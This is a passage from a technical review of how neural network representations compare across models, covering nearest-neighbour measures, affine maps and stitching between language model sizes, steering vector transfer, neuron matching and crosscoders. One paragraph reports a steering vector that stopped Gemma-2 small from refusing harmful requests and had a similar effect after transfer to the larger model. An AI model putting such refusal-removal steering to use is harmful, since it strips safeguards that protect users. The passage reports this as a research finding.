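The gaps don't fit the density account well. Zhang and colleagues predict larger gaps for larger differences in density, and rank language as the most compact and point clouds as the least. Language and point clouds should then have the largest gap, but the gap between vision and point clouds is larger.

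Dimension could matter too, because the synthetic tests used spaces of equal dimension and real networks differ in width. However, the sign of the gap didn't depend on the number of parameters, which makes width less likely to be the main cause. This result is also a problem for the claim about convergence, because one would expect the gap to change with size if larger networks were moving towards language. A gap at one point in time doesn't show movement, and Zhang and colleagues leave changes during training to future work.

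The use of cosine similarity as the distance metric is another possible cause. *Maximally informative feature selection using Information Imbalance* (2024) argues that nearest neighbours depend less on the choice of distance than far-apart points do. But *Atomistic Descriptor Optimization Using Complementary Euclidean and Geodesic Distance Information* (2024) finds that, for atomic structures, straight-line distances can differ fundamentally from geodesic distances, which follow curved paths. Even small changes in the neighbours could matter when a gap is only one percentage point.

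### Shared neighbours and shared concepts

Rotating a representation doesn't change the distances between inputs, so it doesn't change their nearest neighbours. If the rival toy classifier's neurons for area and aspect ratio have the same variance as the height and width neurons they replace, its neighbours are the same as the nested classifier's. Information imbalance then gives both classifiers the same scores, as linear decoding does. It can show that two networks arrange inputs alike, but not that they use the same concepts.

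Class membership alone can also produce a low score. Suppose a trained network separates ten equally common classes perfectly, and compare it with random clusters, one per class. An input's nearest neighbour in the clusters is an arbitrary member of its class, so that neighbour's average rank in the trained network is about $N/20$, which gives a score of 0.1. This matches the score of DeepSeek-V3's captions at predicting DINOv2.

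The two kinds of test can give conflicting results for the same pair of representations. In this table, $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and all other variables are independent and normally distributed. The linear scores are for plenty of data, and the imbalances in the last row are for 2,500 points.

| $A$ | $B$ | $R^2$, $A \to B$ | $R^2$, $B \to A$ | $\Delta(A \to B)$ | $\Delta(B \to A)$ |
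|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $x^2$ | 0 | 0 | near 0 | 0.67 |
| $a,\ b$, rescaled $a^2$ and $b^2$ | $a,\ b$ | 1 | 0.5 | near 0 | near 0 |
| 100,000 numbers | a tenth of them | 1 | 0.1 | about 0.4 | about 0.4 |

In the first row, $x$ determines $x^2$, but $x^2$ doesn't determine the sign of $x$. Only information imbalance detects this asymmetry. The second row is the recoded case from the earlier table of factors, which information imbalance handles correctly. The third row is the high-dimensional case, where linear decoding correctly detects the containment but information imbalance doesn't.

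Nearest-neighbour measures and linear decoding can also disagree because of scale. Glielmo and colleagues generated points with three independent coordinates, $x$, $y$ and $z$, where the spread of $z$ was a tenth of the others'. By their measure, $xyz$ and $xy$ were practically equivalent, although $xy$ has no information about $z$. Variance-weighted $R^2$ also gives little weight to low-variance signals, as the toy classifiers with a faint colour neuron showed. But linear regression from $xyz$ recovers $z$ exactly, because it can give a weak signal a large weight. Nearest neighbours in $xyz$ depend mostly on $x$ and $y$, so they predict $z$ less well, and adding more high-variance coordinates would make the prediction worse. If a large network carried one of a small network's concepts as a faint signal among many strong ones, a nearest-neighbour test could miss it even though linear decoding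 could find it.

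## Maps between language models of different sizes

Developers often release language models in families, with several sizes trained on the same text. Pairs from one family suit directional tests because both models usually split text into the same tokens, so experimenters can compare their activations token by token. In the most complete study of such pairs, maps from the larger model to the smaller did less damage than maps in the other direction. Across families, though, size did not reliably predict which direction worked better.

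### Training and scoring a map

Each layer of a transformer reads a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. Let $h_S$ and $h_L$ be the residual streams of a small and a large model on the same token, each taken at a chosen layer. The two affine maps are

$$\hat h_L = h_S P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow \qquad\qquad \hat h_S = h_L P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow$$

The experimenter runs both models on a large body of text and picks the matrices and constants that bring the predictions closest to the real activations. One can then score a map in three ways:

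- **Activation error.** Measure the distance between predicted and real activations on new text, usually as an $R^2$.
- **Next-token loss after insertion.** Replace the receiver's residual stream with the predicted one, run the receiver's remaining layers, and see how well it predicts the next token. The rise in loss over the intact receiver is the stitching penalty.
- **Transfer of a direction.** Take a direction that has a known meaning in one model, convert it with the map, and test whether it has the same meaning in the other.

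Researchers transfer two kinds of direction, linear probes and steering vectors. An experimenter adds a steering vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour, for example to make it answer in French.

Steering vectors and probes transfer through opposite maps. To use a small model's steering vector in a large model, one multiplies it by $P_\uparrow$, so the test is small → large. A small model's probe can be applied to a large model only after $P_\downarrow$ converts the large model's activations, so that test is large → small. Only the probe result is evidence that the large model has the small one's information, although a paper may describe both as transfer from the small model to the large one.

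### The rank limit on small → large maps

Pythia-160M has a residual stream of 768 numbers, and Pythia-410M has one of 1,024. A linear map from the first to the second is a 768 × 1,024 matrix, whose rank is at most 768. Its outputs therefore fill at most 768 of Pythia-410M's 1,024 dimensions, and in at least 256 directions the prediction is the same for every token. A map from 410M to 160M has no such limit, because 1,024 inputs are enough to reach all 768 output dimensions.

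As with the reverse score of a linear probe, the small → large score cannot exceed the share of the receiver's variance in its largest principal components, here the top 768. If all 1,024 directions had equal variance, this limit would be 0.75, while the large → small score could still reach 1.

*Linear operators between language model families*, an unreviewed set of results on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that the 768 largest components held 98.6% of the variance in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model but only 75.7% in the 7-billion-parameter one. A linear map from a source of width 768 could therefore predict almost all of the variance in the smaller model, but at most about three quarters of it in the larger one.

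This limit applies to the map and doesn't show that the small model lacks information. The large model's extra 256 directions could hold nonlinear functions of the same 768 numbers, as in the recoded case in the earlier table of factors. Many researchers also think language models represent more features than they have dimensions, by using overlapping directions for features that rarely occur together. If so, we can't infer the number of concepts in a model from its width.

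### Three pairs from the same family

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, measured the loss after insertion in both directions. They used pairs from Pythia, from OpenAI's GPT-2 and from Google's Gemma-2. For each pair they fixed a layer in the small model and chose the layer of the large model whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They then trained the up and down maps together on 180,000 samples of web text, minimising four errors:

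$$\lVert \hat h_L - h_L\rVert^2 + \lVert \hat h_S - h_S\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert \text{down}(\text{up}(h_S)) - h_S\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert \text{up}(\text{down}(h_L)) - h_L\rVert^2$$

The last two terms train each map to invert the other. The table gives the next-token losses, with the increase over the intact receiver's loss in brackets. In the last column, the large model's own activations are mapped into the small model's space and back.

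| Small and large model | Small alone | Large alone | Small → large | Large → small | Large → small → large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+0.85) | 4.21 (+0.61) | 3.29 (+0.15) |
| GPT-2 small, medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+0.31) | 3.35 (+0.28) | 2.81 (+0.04) |
| Gemma-2 2B, 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+0.92) | 2.73 (+0.21) | 2.66 (+0.30) |

The penalty was lower for large → small in all three pairs, as expected if the large models contained the small ones' information. The gap was wide for Gemma and tiny for GPT-2. As in the image experiments, a different baseline can reverse the order. For Pythia and GPT-2, the small → large hybrid had the lower loss because its receiver, the large model, was already better before stitching.

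But the large → small maps were far from perfect. If the large model had a linear copy of everything the small model's upper layers needed, the penalty would have been about zero, but it ranged from 0.21 to 0.61. All six hybrids also did worse than the small model alone. The missing information may have been in another layer of the large model, since each map took input from only one, or it may have been present in nonlinear form.

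The last column shows that most of the small → large penalty must have a cause other than rank. The round trip passes the large model's own activity through the small model's width, so it has the same rank limit as the small → large map but starts with the right information. For GPT-2 its penalty was 0.04, so the rank limit need not account for more than 0.04 of the 0.31 small → large penalty. For Pythia the figure is at most 0.15 of 0.85, and for Gemma at most 0.30 of 0.92.

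The opposite round trip, from the small model to the large one and back, raised the loss by less than 1% in every pair. This is weak evidence about the models because almost any map into a larger space can be undone. A random up map with a matching down map would do equally well.

Chen and colleagues conclude that models of different sizes in the same family share features to a useful degree, but that differences in how the two models use their activations prevent linear maps from recovering the large model's full performance. The losses they report support this, but two things limit what those losses show about direction. First, the maps were trained together, so each is a compromise between predicting the receiver's activations and inverting the other map, and the two penalties aren't independent measurements. Second, they don't report the losses for an untrained source.

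### Which of the small model's features carry over

Chen and colleagues also used the maps to transfer whole sparse autoencoders between models. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions, called features. To apply a small model's autoencoder to a large model, one maps the large model's activations into the small model's space, runs the autoencoder, and maps the result back. Because the maps are affine, these three steps combine into a single new autoencoder for the large model.

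The transferred autoencoders left 52% of the variance unexplained in Pythia-160M, 39% in GPT-2 medium and 42% in Gemma-2 9B. The same autoencoders had left 17%, 11% and 21% unexplained in their original models. Part of the increase again comes from the rank limit, since a transferred autoencoder can read and write only within a subspace whose dimension equals the small model's width.

The transferred autoencoders worked better as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, an autoencoder that started from the transferred one reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than one that started from random weights. The map took roughly 1% of the computation of a full training run. But the saving assumes that the small model's autoencoder has already been trained. By the paper's estimates, that takes 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, more than half of the 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for the large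 one, so training the small one just for this purpose would use more computation than it saved.

The features moved less during training when they started from the transferred autoencoder, which suggests the map had put them near useful positions. But an autoencoder can also settle close to wherever it starts, so this isn't strong evidence that the large model would have had the same features anyway.

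Probes transferred well from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, which, as explained above, tests the large → small map. A probe trained on the small model's activations was about as accurate on the large model as one trained on the large model's own activations. Probes built from a few autoencoder features also did better than chance on most of the eight datasets. They did poorly at identifying programming languages and human languages until the researchers retrained them on the same transferred features.

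To find out which features carried over, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences so that the structure stayed the same but the meaning changed. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called features that were active in every version structural (such as one for the last comma of a list) and the rest semantic (such as one for food). They then estimated each feature's effect on next-token prediction in both models and correlated the estimates.

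In the GPT-2 pair, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. The features that transferred badly are a problem for concept inclusion but don't refute it, because the down map may have failed to read them and the sorting into structural and semantic was noisy.

The researchers also looked at features with a known function in GPT-2 small. Two "entropy" features, which have a large norm and write mostly to directions that barely affect which token the model predicts, kept these properties after transfer. A feature that switches off an attention head by making it attend to the first token of the text also kept its role, but in GPT-2 medium it had the opposite effect as well. This check covered only three features, but it tested more than whether a map can find information.

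Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings. Their feature analysis couldn't test this because it started from the small model's features and did not identify which of the large model's features the small model lacked.

### Steering in both directions

Chen and colleagues did transfer steering vectors both ways. They computed a vector for each of 20 European languages and used it to make Gemma-2 answer English prompts in that language. Averaging their published results over the languages gives:

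| Receiver | Answers in the target language, own vector | Answers in the target language, transferred vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 54% | 29% (9B → 2B) |
| Gemma-2 9B | 32% | 22% (2B → 9B) |

Transferred steering vectors worked more often from the large model to the small one than in the other direction. But the small model (2B) was also easier to steer with its own vectors, which is a property of the receiver. Vectors transferred from small to large achieved 71% of the success rate of the receiver's own vectors, compared with 54% from large to small.

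Even that comparison is unreliable because the 9B model's own vectors failed for some languages. In the 9B model, its own French vector produced French 9% of the time, while the 2B model's vector did so 69% of the time. The asymmetry is clearest for Greek. In the 2B model, the 9B model's vector produced Greek answers 48% of the time, compared with 85% for the 2B model's own vector. In the 9B model, the 2B model's vector produced them only 4% of the time, compared with 87% for the 9B model's own vector. Languages common in web text generally transferred better than rare ones.

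### The linear representation transferability hypothesis

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, turn the idea behind these maps into a general claim. If two models share a tokenizer and training data, an affine map should approximately convert a layer of one into some layer of the other. Their explanation is that all such models draw on one universal set of features, and that each model keeps a lower-dimensional projection of it. Writing $u$ for the universal representation of an input,

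$$h_S = M_S\,u + b_S \qquad\qquad h_L = M_L\,u + b_L$$

To map one model to another, their formula first recovers $u$ from the source and then projects it into the receiver. But it can't recover the parts of $u$ that the source's projection discarded. If $u$ varies in every direction, an exact map exists only when each row of the receiver's matrix is a linear combination of the rows of the source's matrix. So when the small model's subspace lies strictly inside the large model's, only the map from large to small can be exact. The framework is therefore compatible with containment and would predict this asymmetry, although Bello and colleagues don't draw this conclusion.

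They trained their maps between activations on ten million tokens, and only from Gemma-2 2B to Gemma-2 9B. They used layer 20 in both models, which is about three quarters of the way through the 2B model but less than halfway through the 9B one. Chen and colleagues had matched layer 20 of the 2B model with layer 33 of the 9B one. Steering vectors transferred despite the difference in depth. One that stopped the small model from refusing harmful requests had a similar effect on the large model, judging by 15 answers at each steering strength.

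They also tested 13 multiple-choice tasks about attitudes and behaviour, such as whether the model would endorse working in secret. For each question they measured how strongly the 9B model preferred one answer, first with its own steering vector and then with the transferred one. The two sets of preferences had average correlations of 0.73 to 0.98. These correlations are weak evidence on their own, because the model's preferences differ between questions even without steering, and two vectors that did nothing would give a correlation of 1. A comparison with the unsteered model, or with a random vector, would show how much of the correlation came from the transfer.

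A second piece of evidence is weaker still. Bello and colleagues used sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features for each model, and fitted the 2B model's feature directions as linear functions of the 9B model's, which have 3,584 coordinates each. The error was about 114, much lower than for random matrices, and they call this strong evidence that the feature spaces are nearly linearly related. But if each feature direction has length 1, as is common in sparse autoencoders, the whole 2B matrix has a norm of only 128. Fitting it with 3,584 unrelated predictors would leave an error of about 113, so the result may be no better than chance. The random matrices could have done worse just because they had larger entries. The fit also assumes that features with the same number in the two autoencoders correspond, but nothing in their training ensures this.

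One comparison in the paper does bear on direction. Bello and colleagues also predicted the 9B model's activations from the 2B model's sparse features instead of its raw activations. The validation loss fell from 5.94 to 5.44, and steering worked better. The sparse features are computed from the raw activations, so they contain no extra information. But they are nonlinear functions of those activations, and there are far more features than activation dimensions, so the earlier rank limit no longer applies. The small model must therefore contain some of the information that a linear map from its raw activations to the large model's misses.

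### Reading one model through another's output layer

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, found a much larger asymmetry at the end of the network. They mapped a source model's final activations into a receiver's space and used only the receiver's output head, the linear layer that turns activations into scores for each token. They fitted the maps by regression on 4,000 examples and tested them on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

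| Stronger model | Weaker model | Stronger → weaker | Weaker alone | Weaker → stronger | Stronger alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-8B | 68 | 58 | 48 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma3-270M | 68 | 22 | 21 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.2-1B | 69 | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Llama3-8B | Gemma3-270M | 49 | 22 | 20 | 58 |
| Llama3-8B | Llama3.2-1B | 58 | 42 | 36 | 58 |

Gorbett and Jana attribute the asymmetry to the source's capacity, and the table supports this explanation. Qwen2.5-7B scored 68, 68 and 69 through the heads of three models that scored 58, 22 and 42 on their own, so the choice of receiver hardly mattered. Qwen2.5-7B was a better source than Llama3-8B, which is slightly larger but does worse on the exam, so size wasn't the deciding factor.

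The results don't show that the strong model contains the weak one's representation. If the map had reproduced Gemma3-270M's final activations exactly, the hybrid would have matched Gemma's 22% accuracy, which is about chance. It got 68% because the map passed on Qwen's answers without reproducing Gemma's mistakes. *Linear operators between language model families* warns that when a stitched model beats its receiver, the map has failed to recover the receiver. It therefore also reports how often the hybrid and the intact receiver choose the same token, which would be useful here too.

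Generating free text was harder than answering multiple-choice questions. Across 34 pairs, the quality of the hybrids' text depended strongly on how similarly the two models split words into tokens (its correlation with the rate of exact matches was 0.90). Every source model with fewer than 4 billion parameters produced poor text. When Gorbett and Jana repeated the analysis at different depths, the alignment failed almost entirely in early and middle layers and appeared only in the last one or two. They conclude that the models share an output format rather than internal reasoning.

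That seems right for their pairs, most of which came from different families. It is consistent with the middle-layer maps of Chen and colleagues, who used models with the same tokenizer and training data. Chen and colleagues also ran the receiver's remaining layers, which could correct some errors in the map.

Gorbett and Jana also mapped between embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, and reused the receiver's classifier. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 5.8 percentage points. They tested each of these pairs in one direction only, so the results don't measure asymmetry.

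### Six families in both directions

*Linear operators between language model families* makes the widest two-way comparison, covering Mistral-7B, four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and GPT-2. Its score is stricter than ordinary $R^2$ because it counts only what the map predicts beyond the current token. Both models see that token, and its identity accounts for much of the variance in any residual stream, so raw scores are high even for unrelated models. For each pair of models and each direction, the study fits one matrix for all layers together. The last row is the average of each column.

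| Source ↓ / receiver → | Mistral | Qwen2.5 | SmolLM2 | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | – | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.29 | – | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.19 | 0.55 | – | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.39 | – | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.18 | – | 0.47 |
| GPT-2 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.23 | – |
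| Average | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The larger model was the better predictor in only 7 of the 15 pairs. One of these was Mistral and GPT-2, where the score was 0.37 for predicting the smaller model from the larger and 0.16 for the reverse. That pair on its own would suggest that the larger model's representations contain the smaller's, but OLMo-1B predicted Mistral-7B better than Mistral-7B predicted OLMo-1B.

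The pattern is better explained by which model is being predicted. Every source predicted Qwen2.5 fairly well, and none predicted OLMo well. In 13 of the 15 pairs, prediction was better into the model that the other four models also predicted better. One exception is Mistral and Pythia, whose very high scores are unexplained, according to the page.

OLMo is hard to predict from the other models but reasonably good at predicting them. A model that contained the others' information and more would show this pattern, but it is implausible that a model with a billion parameters contains Mistral-7B. Strong signals peculiar to OLMo would also produce low scores when predicting it, whether or not those signals carried any concepts.

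The study also held the receiver fixed and used Qwen2.5 models of four sizes as the source. When it kept 768 principal components of each source, the score fell from 0.58 for the smallest to 0.55 for the largest. When it kept enough components to hold 85% of each source's variance, the score rose from 0.51 to 0.57. The second comparison seems fairer, because 768 components leave out a quarter of the largest model's variance. The rise could have occurred because the larger sources had more predictors, but untrained models of the same sizes scored about zero or below. The second comparison is therefore modest evidence that larger sources hold more of what the receiver represents.

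Another experiment tested whether GPT-2 could use a prediction made from Qwen's activations. The researchers predicted the output of a GPT-2 attention head that helps continue repeated sequences, then inserted the prediction into GPT-2. This restored 98% of the head's effect, compared with 9% when the prediction came from an untrained Qwen. The experiment covers only one head and one direction, from Qwen to GPT-2, but unlike the scores in the table, it links a linear prediction to a specific computation.

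The maps also did worse on kinds of text they had not been fitted on. The score for maps fitted on web text fell from 0.44 to 0.39 on Wikipedia and to 0.17 on computer code.

### A close match that the receiver couldn't use

Predicting a model's activations accurately doesn't guarantee that a map will work when its predictions are inserted into that model. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, trained a linear map from layer 8 of Pythia-160M to layer 16 of Pythia-410M, after scaling Pythia-410M's activations to length 1. The predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the real activations (1 means the same direction) and an $R^2$ of 0.88. Zhang and Xin then inserted the predictions into Pythia-410M while it answered 396 questions that required combining several facts from a passage.

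| What the researchers inserted | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% |
| The receiver's own activations | 8.8% |
| A small amount of the prediction, added to the receiver's activations | 9.3% |
| A blend with 30% of the prediction | 4.9% |
| The prediction alone | 0.3% |
| The prediction alone, rescaled to the receiver's normal length | 0.8% |
| Predictions for the wrong questions | 0.6% |
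| Random vectors of normal length | 0.0% |

The 9.3% accuracy isn't a reliable improvement over the 8.8% the receiver reached with its own activations, since the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. This isn't very surprising, because the receiver had already read the whole passage and even a perfect map would only have given it back those same activations. The drop to below 1% when the prediction replaced the receiver's activations is more informative.

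The unscaled predictions were about 80 times too short, but correcting their length barely helped, so the errors in their direction must have mattered. A cosine of 0.97 still leaves an angle of about 13 degrees, or an error of roughly 23% of the vector's length. If most of each vector reflects the current token and other common signals, an error that large could erase whatever was specific to the question.

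The test with predictions for the wrong questions supports this, because the right predictions did hardly any better (0.8% compared with 0.6%, a difference of about one question out of 396). The experiment thus gives no sign that the inserted activations carried usable information about the particular question. Zhang and Xin, however, take the failure of the wrong predictions as a sign that the match between prediction and question matters.

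Small → large maps can work. GPT-2 medium predicted text about as well as GPT-2 small when Chen and colleagues gave it the smaller model's activations. Errors matter less when predicting the next word of ordinary text than when combining facts over a long answer, and Pythia-410M was weak at the latter task to begin with. Zhang and Xin tested only small → large maps, so we can't tell whether Pythia-160M would have done better with activations from Pythia-410M.

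### Three explanations for a better direction

When large → small beats small → large, at least three things could be responsible:

- **The source has more information.** The large model represents things that the small one doesn't, so it can supply what the small one needs but not the reverse.
- **The receiver is more tolerant.** Both maps make errors, but the small model's remaining layers suffer less from them.
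- **The target is easier to predict.** The small model's activity may lie mostly in a few strong directions, or depend mostly on the current token, so that almost any source predicts it well.

Only the first is evidence of containment. The explanations make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes one side of the pair and keeps the other fixed:

| Measurement | What it separates | Who made it |
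|---|---|---|
| Same receiver, different trained and untrained sources | A better source from an easy target or a tolerant receiver | *Linear operators between language model families*; Gorbett and Jana, without untrained sources |
| Same source, different receivers, scored on activations | An easy target from a better source | *Linear operators between language model families* |
| Linear and nonlinear maps for the same pair | Missing information from recoded information | Bello and colleagues, small → large only |
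| Equal-sized errors added to each receiver's own activations | A tolerant receiver from a good map | None of these studies, in both receivers |

Chen and colleagues' round trips come closest to testing each model's tolerance for distortion, because they feed each model a distorted version of its own activity. But the distortions differed in size, because the small model's activity fits easily into the large model's space but not the reverse. Zhang and Xin inserted random vectors and the receiver's own activations, but only in Pythia-410M.

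So the lower large → small penalties within families could still be partly due to the receiver. One could test this by measuring each map's activation error, adding random errors of the same relative size to each intact receiver, and comparing how much performance each loses. If Gemma-2 2B lost much less than Gemma-2 9B from equal errors, its greater tolerance would explain at least some of the gap. If they lost about the same amount, one could then predict each model from several other sources to see whether the 2B model is easier to predict.

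## Matching individual features across networks

Even a perfect map between two networks' layers would not reveal which concepts each network uses, as the nested and rival toy classifiers showed. To tell those classifiers apart, an experimenter has to compare units smaller than whole layers. In the nested classifier, a single neuron correlates perfectly with the small network's height neuron. In the rival classifier, which tracks area and aspect ratio, no neuron correlates with the height neuron above 0.71.

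### Pairing neurons

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, made an early attempt at this kind of comparison. They trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet on ImageNet, changing only the starting weights, and all four reached an accuracy of about 58.7%. They then took two copies and computed the correlation between every pair of neurons in the same layer. Many neurons had a nearly perfect partner in the other network, but many others had no partner with a correlation above 0.5:

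| Convolutional layer | Neurons without a partner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

A correlation of 0.5 is a low threshold, since one neuron then explains only a quarter of the other's variance. Both of the small toy classifier's neurons would reach it in the rival case. The choice of correlation as the measure doesn't seem to be the main problem, because mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, gave similar pairings.

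Li and colleagues suggest that some neurons lack a partner because the two networks divide the same information differently. For example, one network might use six neurons for human faces and the other five. They therefore trained linear maps to predict each neuron from the other network's neurons, with a penalty that drove most of the weights to zero. Each prediction needed an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that the networks shared small subspaces but used different axes within them, like the rotated network in the earlier table of factors.

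In the three deeper layers, the maps predicted poorly even without the penalty. The networks may have differed more there, or the maps may have been poorly trained. A light penalty reduced the error in all five layers, which suggests that the unpenalized maps were not the best available.

These results make it harder to test inclusion by counting matched neurons. The networks had the same size, training data and accuracy, yet each had many neurons with no close counterpart in the other. So if a neuron in a small network has no match in a large one, the difference in size may not be the reason. A large network also has more candidates for each match, which makes close matches more likely even if it is untrained, so the equal-size and untrained controls matter here too.

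### Matching groups of neurons

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, replaced pairs of neurons with groups. Let $X$ be a group of neurons in one network and $Y$ a group in the other, and let $z_v$ list neuron $v$'s activations on all the images. The groups match if a weighted sum of the neurons in either group can closely approximate each neuron in the other:

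$$\text{dist}(z_x, \text{span}(z_Y)) \le \epsilon \lVert z_x \rVert \ \text{ for all } x \in X, \qquad \text{dist}(z_y, \text{span}(z_X)) \le \epsilon \lVert z_y \rVert \ \text{ for all } y \in Y$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ is 0 for an exact match. To find the largest match, one starts with all the neurons in both layers, removes any that can't be predicted from the other layer's remaining neurons, and repeats until there are none left to remove. Wang and colleagues prove that this procedure finds a unique maximum match. They score two layers by the share of their combined neurons that belong to it. They also define a simple match as one that isn't a union of smaller matches.

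Simple matches can distinguish nested from rival concepts. For both pairs of toy classifiers, the maximum match leaves out only the colour neuron, so the score is 4/5. But the nested pair has two simple matches, one for height and one for width. The rival pair has only one, which joins both of the small network's neurons to the area and aspect-ratio neurons. Neither the stitching penalty nor $R^2$ shows this difference.

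When Wang and colleagues compared networks of the same architecture trained from different starting weights, most convolutional layers had very low scores, and in deep networks the scores were almost zero. Layers near the input or the output sometimes scored higher, which the researchers attribute to the shared images and labels. Even these layers had few small simple matches.

One possible reason for such low scores is that the neurons have to predict each other in both directions. Suppose the large toy classifier had neurons for height plus colour, width plus colour, and colour alone. Subtracting the third neuron from the first would give height exactly, so the large → small $R^2$ would be 1. But the small network doesn't represent colour, so it couldn't predict any of the three neurons closely. The procedure would remove all three, then both of the small network's neurons, giving a score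 of 0.

Wang and colleagues ask whether the networks really learned different representations or whether subspace matching is the wrong measure. Subspace matching is too strict for testing containment. A better test would be one-way and measure how few of the large network's neurons are needed to predict each neuron in the small network. Li and colleagues used sparse maps to do this for networks of equal size.

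### From neurons to sparse features

More recent work compares the features that sparse autoencoders learn, rather than neurons. An autoencoder's list of features, called its dictionary, usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons. Because the autoencoder can use only a few features at a time, it favours some axes over others. For example, if most objects in a dataset were unusual in height or in width but not both, a single height or width feature would be enough to describe most of them, while describing them by area and aspect ratio would take two features.

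The features an autoencoder finds don't depend on which directions the neurons align with. Rotating all of a layer's activations would rotate the best dictionary with them, and each feature would still respond to the same inputs. An autoencoder could therefore find height and width in the rival classifier too, even though its neurons track area and aspect ratio. That result would be correct if a concept is a direction that stands out in the network's activity, but not if a concept is whatever the network's later layers use. Finding out what they use requires changing the activations.

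### Features that seem exclusive to one model

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns a single dictionary for two models. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024 to study how fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) changes a model's representations. Each feature $j$ has one activity $f_j(x)$ for an input $x$ but a separate direction in each model:

$$h^{\text{base}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}} \qquad\qquad h^{\text{chat}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

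A crosscoder feature counts as shared if its two directions have about the same length, and as exclusive to one model if the other model's direction has a length near zero. A crosscoder trained on a small and a large model would therefore seem to offer a simple test of inclusion, since the small model should have no exclusive features if the large model's representations contain its own.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that such labels can be badly wrong. They compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, using activations from the middle layer. The original kind of crosscoder keeps features sparse with an L1 penalty:

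$$\sum_j f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert\right)$$

This penalty can produce false exclusive features in two ways. In **complete shrinkage**, both models represent a concept, but it is weaker in the base model. Shortening the base direction to zero can then reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. In **latent decoupling**, the crosscoder uses exclusive features for a shared concept. For example, it might learn one feature for the chat model and another for the base model, both active on the same inputs. The penalty adds up the same two lengths as it would for a single shared feature, so training does not favour the correct description.

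To find the false labels, Minder and colleagues took each feature's direction in the chat model and calculated how strongly it was present in each model's activations. The ratio of the two strengths should be near 0 for an exclusive feature and near 1 for a shared one. They counted a label as false if the ratio was above 0.6.

They then trained crosscoders with a different rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of inputs. This rule doesn't penalise the length of a direction, so there is less pressure to shrink the weaker one. It also discourages splitting a shared concept into two features, because they would take up two of the limited places. The table gives the results for five pairs of models, each a model and its fine-tuned version.

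| Fine-tuned model | Labelled exclusive, L1 | False, L1 | Labelled exclusive, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |

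BatchTopK labelled far fewer features as exclusive, but it was better at finding truly exclusive ones. Minder and colleagues checked the 3,176 features that each Gemma chat crosscoder ranked as most exclusive, and 301 of the BatchTopK features passed the strictest version of the check, compared with 13 of the L1 features. The features that BatchTopK labelled as exclusive to the chat model include some that respond to false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings and requests it should refuse.

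Minder and colleagues point out that the new rule has its own bias, toward shared features. Suppose a shared feature would reduce the error by 0.6 in each model, and an exclusive one would reduce it by 1.0 in one model. Training favors the shared feature because it reduces the total error by 1.2 rather than 1.0. If a BatchTopK crosscoder found no features exclusive to a small model, this bias could be part of the reason. The L1 penalty would instead tend to make inclusion look false.

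To test whether the exclusive features matter, Minder and colleagues used them to make the base model's activations more like the chat model's, then ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. This is base → chat stitching, with the features replacing the stitcher. Near the start of an answer, the more exclusive half of the 3,176 top-ranked BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions (measured by KL divergence), and the other half closed 6%. With L1, the more exclusive half did no better than the other. But over whole answers, the part of the chat model's activations that the dictionary failed to capture closed slightly more of the gap than all the features together, so the features miss much of the difference between the two models.

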